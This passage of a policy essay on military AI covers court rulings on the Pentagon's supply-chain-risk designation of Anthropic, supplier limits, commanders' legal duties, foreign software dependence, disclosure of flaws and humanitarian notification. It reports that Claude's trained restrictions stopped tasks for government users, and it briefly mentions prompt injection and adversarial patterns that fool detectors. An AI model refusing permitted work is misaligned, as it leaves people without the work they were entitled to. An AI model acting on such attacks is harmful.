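In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim about a backdoor and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic, which she attributed mainly to the company's public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier. It could have ended the contract without calling the company a danger.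 Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, not the one for national security users. In response to the point about remote access, the judges observed that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes them, so it has to take new versions, each shaped by Anthropic. They held that the company's motives didn't matter.

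On free speech, the majority said that Anthropic had argued publicly for limits for years without penalty and that the department acted only when the negotiations failed, according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

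The majority was right that a supplier that can't change today's model can still decide how next year's will behave, and that tests may miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But this is true of every company that trains its own models, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic would be a greater risk than its competitors. The government's lawyer gave a more specific reason, telling the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). A buyer may reasonably avoid a supplier that might add conditions later, but it is harder to say whether the buyer may also stop its contractors from using that supplier in their work for the department.

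Both rulings stand for now. The August decision set aside the first designation, but the second keeps Claude out of the department's systems. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, Vincent reported that 17 former officials had filed a brief supporting the request, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. On 20 November, with no decision yet, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case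 Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### Supplying a model, limiting it or refusing

OpenAI chose to supply its models under different limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" but keeps the models in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI runs and updates. OpenAI considers its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's because of this setup and because its own security-cleared staff remain involved, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*.

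On these descriptions, OpenAI has more technical power to interfere with a military user than Anthropic had, yet the department accepted OpenAI's arrangement. This suggests that its main disagreement with Anthropic was over who decides which uses are allowed, more than over who could switch a system off. OpenAI's arrangement also has a practical drawback, since a unit can't reach a model in the cloud if an enemy has jammed its communications.

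A company could instead let the military use its model for any lawful purpose. The military could then plan without worrying about the supplier's policy, and the company would keep its access to officers who might listen to its warnings. But the company would have no contractual right to stop the military from using the model for tasks it knew the model did badly. Anthropic's limits preserved that right on paper, but it told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

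In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Google's work on Project Maven, the company refused to renew the contract. Other companies took over the work, and Maven became the system that the US military used in Iran. Google kept its engineers out of the project but could no longer influence the system's safeguards. In 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. As in the race model, holding back achieves more when competitors do the same.

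If every leading supplier insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by switching. But a handful of companies would then be making a decision that belongs to elected lawmakers. A law against the two uses would bind every supplier equally and remove the objection about vetoes. But passing a law would take longer than negotiating a contract, and Congress might decide to permit the uses.

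### Commanders' legal duties

A commander can rely on the software, verify its advice or override it, but the law of armed conflict restricts that choice. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers these duties of precaution binding on all states as customary law.

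The ICRC says that the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks must make these legal judgements themselves, and that AI may support their judgement but not replace it. To meet the duty to verify, an officer who is shown a score of 94% therefore has to know enough about the system and its sources to judge how reliable the score is, and should check it against other information where feasible. The ICRC also warns that faster recommendations can leave people too little time to do this.

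"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A ship's crew with a missile two minutes away may have to rely on the software, but a staff that has had a building on its target list for a month can order a new image. Software can also make more precautions feasible. If the screen shows that a record is seven years old, the commander will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have known.

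Staff can focus verification on targets with old records. Suppose 300 of 1,000 daily nominations depend on records more than a year old. Giving each of those a 30-minute check takes 150 hours, or about 13 people on 12-hour shifts. Checking all 1,000 would take about 42 people. The rule would have covered the school in Minab. It would miss a planted record with a false recent date, so staff should also check some recent entries at random.

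The protocol also requires commanders to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or house is civilian. This gives them a legal reason to pause on a warning more readily than they strike on a recommendation. Overriding the software to strike something it has classed as civilian should require even more evidence than following its recommendation to strike, as the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 shows.

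Legal review comes earlier. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Software that only recommends targets is not obviously any of these, but the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that Article 36 should cover it when it influences how forces conduct attacks. That makes sense, because an army that changes how it selects targets has arguably changed its method of warfare. Reviewers can catch a design that hides the age of records or leaves no way to suspend a strike. But the commander learns little from their review about a version the supplier releases six months later, unless the lawyers review that version too.

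### Relying on another country's software

NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and many smaller states could not build anything comparable. If those states refuse foreign software, more people may die in attacks it would have helped stop. But relying on it gives the government or company behind it the power to withdraw it.

In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, during a dispute over peace talks, and also cut off its access to some commercial satellite images. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk had ordered SpaceX to switch off its Starlink satellite internet service in part of Ukraine during a counter-offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Command software needs both images and a connection, though neither case involved an AI model.

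Suppose a foreign system detects 90% of incoming drones, a domestic one detects 60%, and a country with neither detects 20%. If q is the chance of losing the foreign system during a war, a country that relies on it alone will detect more drones than with the domestic one when

0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q > 0.60

or when q is below about 43%. At a 10% risk, the foreign system gives an average of 83%. Keeping the domestic system as a fallback raises this to 87%, and also weakens the supplier's threat to leave. The average is too optimistic if a patron is most likely to withdraw help when it wants a concession, which may be when the attacks are heaviest.

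A fallback doesn't protect against a system that somebody has altered but that still runs, and the customer may not notice the change. A contract can require the supplier to report changes, but this works only if the supplier complies. A state can test every update, run the software on its own computers and keep its target records in a format that another program can read. It can also build its own system, as Ukraine has largely done with Delta, or buy from a company under its own jurisdiction, as France's armed forces ministry chose to do in an agreement with Mistral announced in January 2026. A domestic system reduces the risk from foreign governments, but the state may have to accept a weaker model.

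Even the United States gave itself months to replace Claude. A small ally whose software used Claude through an American contractor could have lost access because of a dispute it had no part in.

### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it secret

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it, so that everyone can fix it, or keep it secret for use against an enemy. The United States has a formal process for weighing these options and published its rules in 2017. Secrecy can put the public at risk. That same year, hackers leaked EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows developed by the US National Security Agency. Others used it in the WannaCry malware, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, apparently after a warning from the agency, but many hospitals hadn't installed it.

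The case for secrecy is stronger if nobody else is likely to find the flaw. In 2017 a RAND study of conventional software estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of a set of secret flaws each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure at 15% to 20% in the same year, using other data. Over five years, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is

1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25

at RAND's rate, and about 56% at a rate of 15%. Both estimates are probably too low for 2026, because AI models now find software flaws much faster.

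Fixing a flaw in an AI model, unlike one in ordinary software, may require retraining, and some flaws, such as prompt injection, have no complete fix. Publishing a pattern that hides trucks from a detector could help enemies for months before every unit has a better model. A government can tell its allies and the developer first and set a later date for publication. The decision is harder when only a rival seems to have the flaw. A state could save lives on its own side by keeping quiet about a weakness in the rival's tank detector. But if a fault makes the rival's warning system report false attacks, silence could get people on both sides killed, so a state that cares about either population has good reason to disclose it. The rival might suspect a trick, though, and the disclosure might reveal how the state found the fault. A partial fix could also encourage the rival to deploy sooner,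 as in the race model.

### Sharing the locations of hospitals and aid sites

Humanitarian organisations often send armed forces the coordinates of hospitals, warehouses and convoys, a practice called humanitarian notification. These organisations can't secure or inspect the targeting systems used around them, so notification may be their only way to influence those systems.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) gave military officials the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, most recently on 29 September 2015. Four days later a US gunship attacked the hospital and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off early without the list of protected sites. They were looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had seized. The coordinates they entered led them to an open field, so they picked the hospital, which matched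 a verbal description of the target. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed the match.

A simple program could have compared the two sets of coordinates in a fraction of a second. Such a check is one of the best arguments for decision-support software, as long as it runs on every strike and the crew receives the warning. MSF telephoned 12 minutes after the attack began, and the headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake. By then the gunship had stopped firing. Notification also failed in Gaza in April 2024, when Israeli drones killed seven workers from World Central Kitchen. The charity had coordinated its movements with the army, but the details had not reached the people who carried out the strikes.

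In Syria, the UN gave several powers, including Russia, the coordinates of hospitals in opposition areas. Aid workers feared that this list was helping the attackers. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that Russian or Syrian attacks since April had damaged at least 27 of the 182 listed sites it had identified. All 27 were hospitals or clinics. It also found that aid groups had submitted some wrong coordinates that the UN failed to catch. The damage shows that the list did not reliably protect hospitals. It doesn't prove that the attackers used the list to find them, since hospitals are large and the attackers could have used drones to watch ambulances arrive. Russia left the arrangement in 2020.

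An aid organisation should consider who will receive the coordinates of its hospitals and clinics. Sharing them makes most sense with a force that is trying to avoid hospitals and might hit one by mistake. Sharing them with a force that attacks hospitals deliberately may only provide evidence for a later investigation, while exposing any clinic the force had not yet found. Organisations can reduce accidental failures by verifying coordinates on site, updating them when a clinic moves and asking for a dated receipt. They can also ask the force to periodically send back the entry it has stored. This would reveal a deleted or altered record, unless an intruder could also change the reply.

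### What joint measures bind states to do

States could work together to reduce some of these risks, but most of the measures they have adopted are voluntary. The main forum outside the UN is REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

| Measure | Main content | Legally binding | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | General call for responsible use | No | About 60 states, including the US and China |
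| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Human involvement, risk assessment, testing | No | About 60 states, without China |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | More practical principles | No | 35 of 85 states attending, without the US or China |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Affirms that international law applies to military AI | No | 159 for, 2 against (Russia and North Korea), 5 abstentions |

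The UN resolution has broad support, but it restates law that already applied. REAIM's principles address the software more directly, but the two countries with the most advanced AI did not join the latest set. Such texts can still be useful, because a defence ministry that has endorsed testing has to explain itself when it doesn't test, and officers from different countries learn which questions to ask. But no inspector checks compliance, and a state that ignores its promise loses little beyond its reputation.

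A hotline requires much less and could matter more during an accident. If a drone crosses a border because of a software fault, its owner can use the hotline to say so before the other side responds. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The 1972 agreement was binding, set rules for how ships should manoeuvre, and brought naval officers together every year. A hotline alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 will need officials on both sides who practise using it and have permission to admit a fault.

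Rivals can also share safety methods without sharing the systems. In the early 1960s US officials spoke publicly about the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to fit its own. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied this and later cases, argues that simple safety devices are easier to share than complex ones, because sharing complex ones requires closer contact and may reveal how a weapon works. By that reasoning, states could safely exchange ways to keep exercise data off live networks or to trace repeated reports to one source. A method for resisting decoys would be harder to share, because it would also help the other side find real targets.
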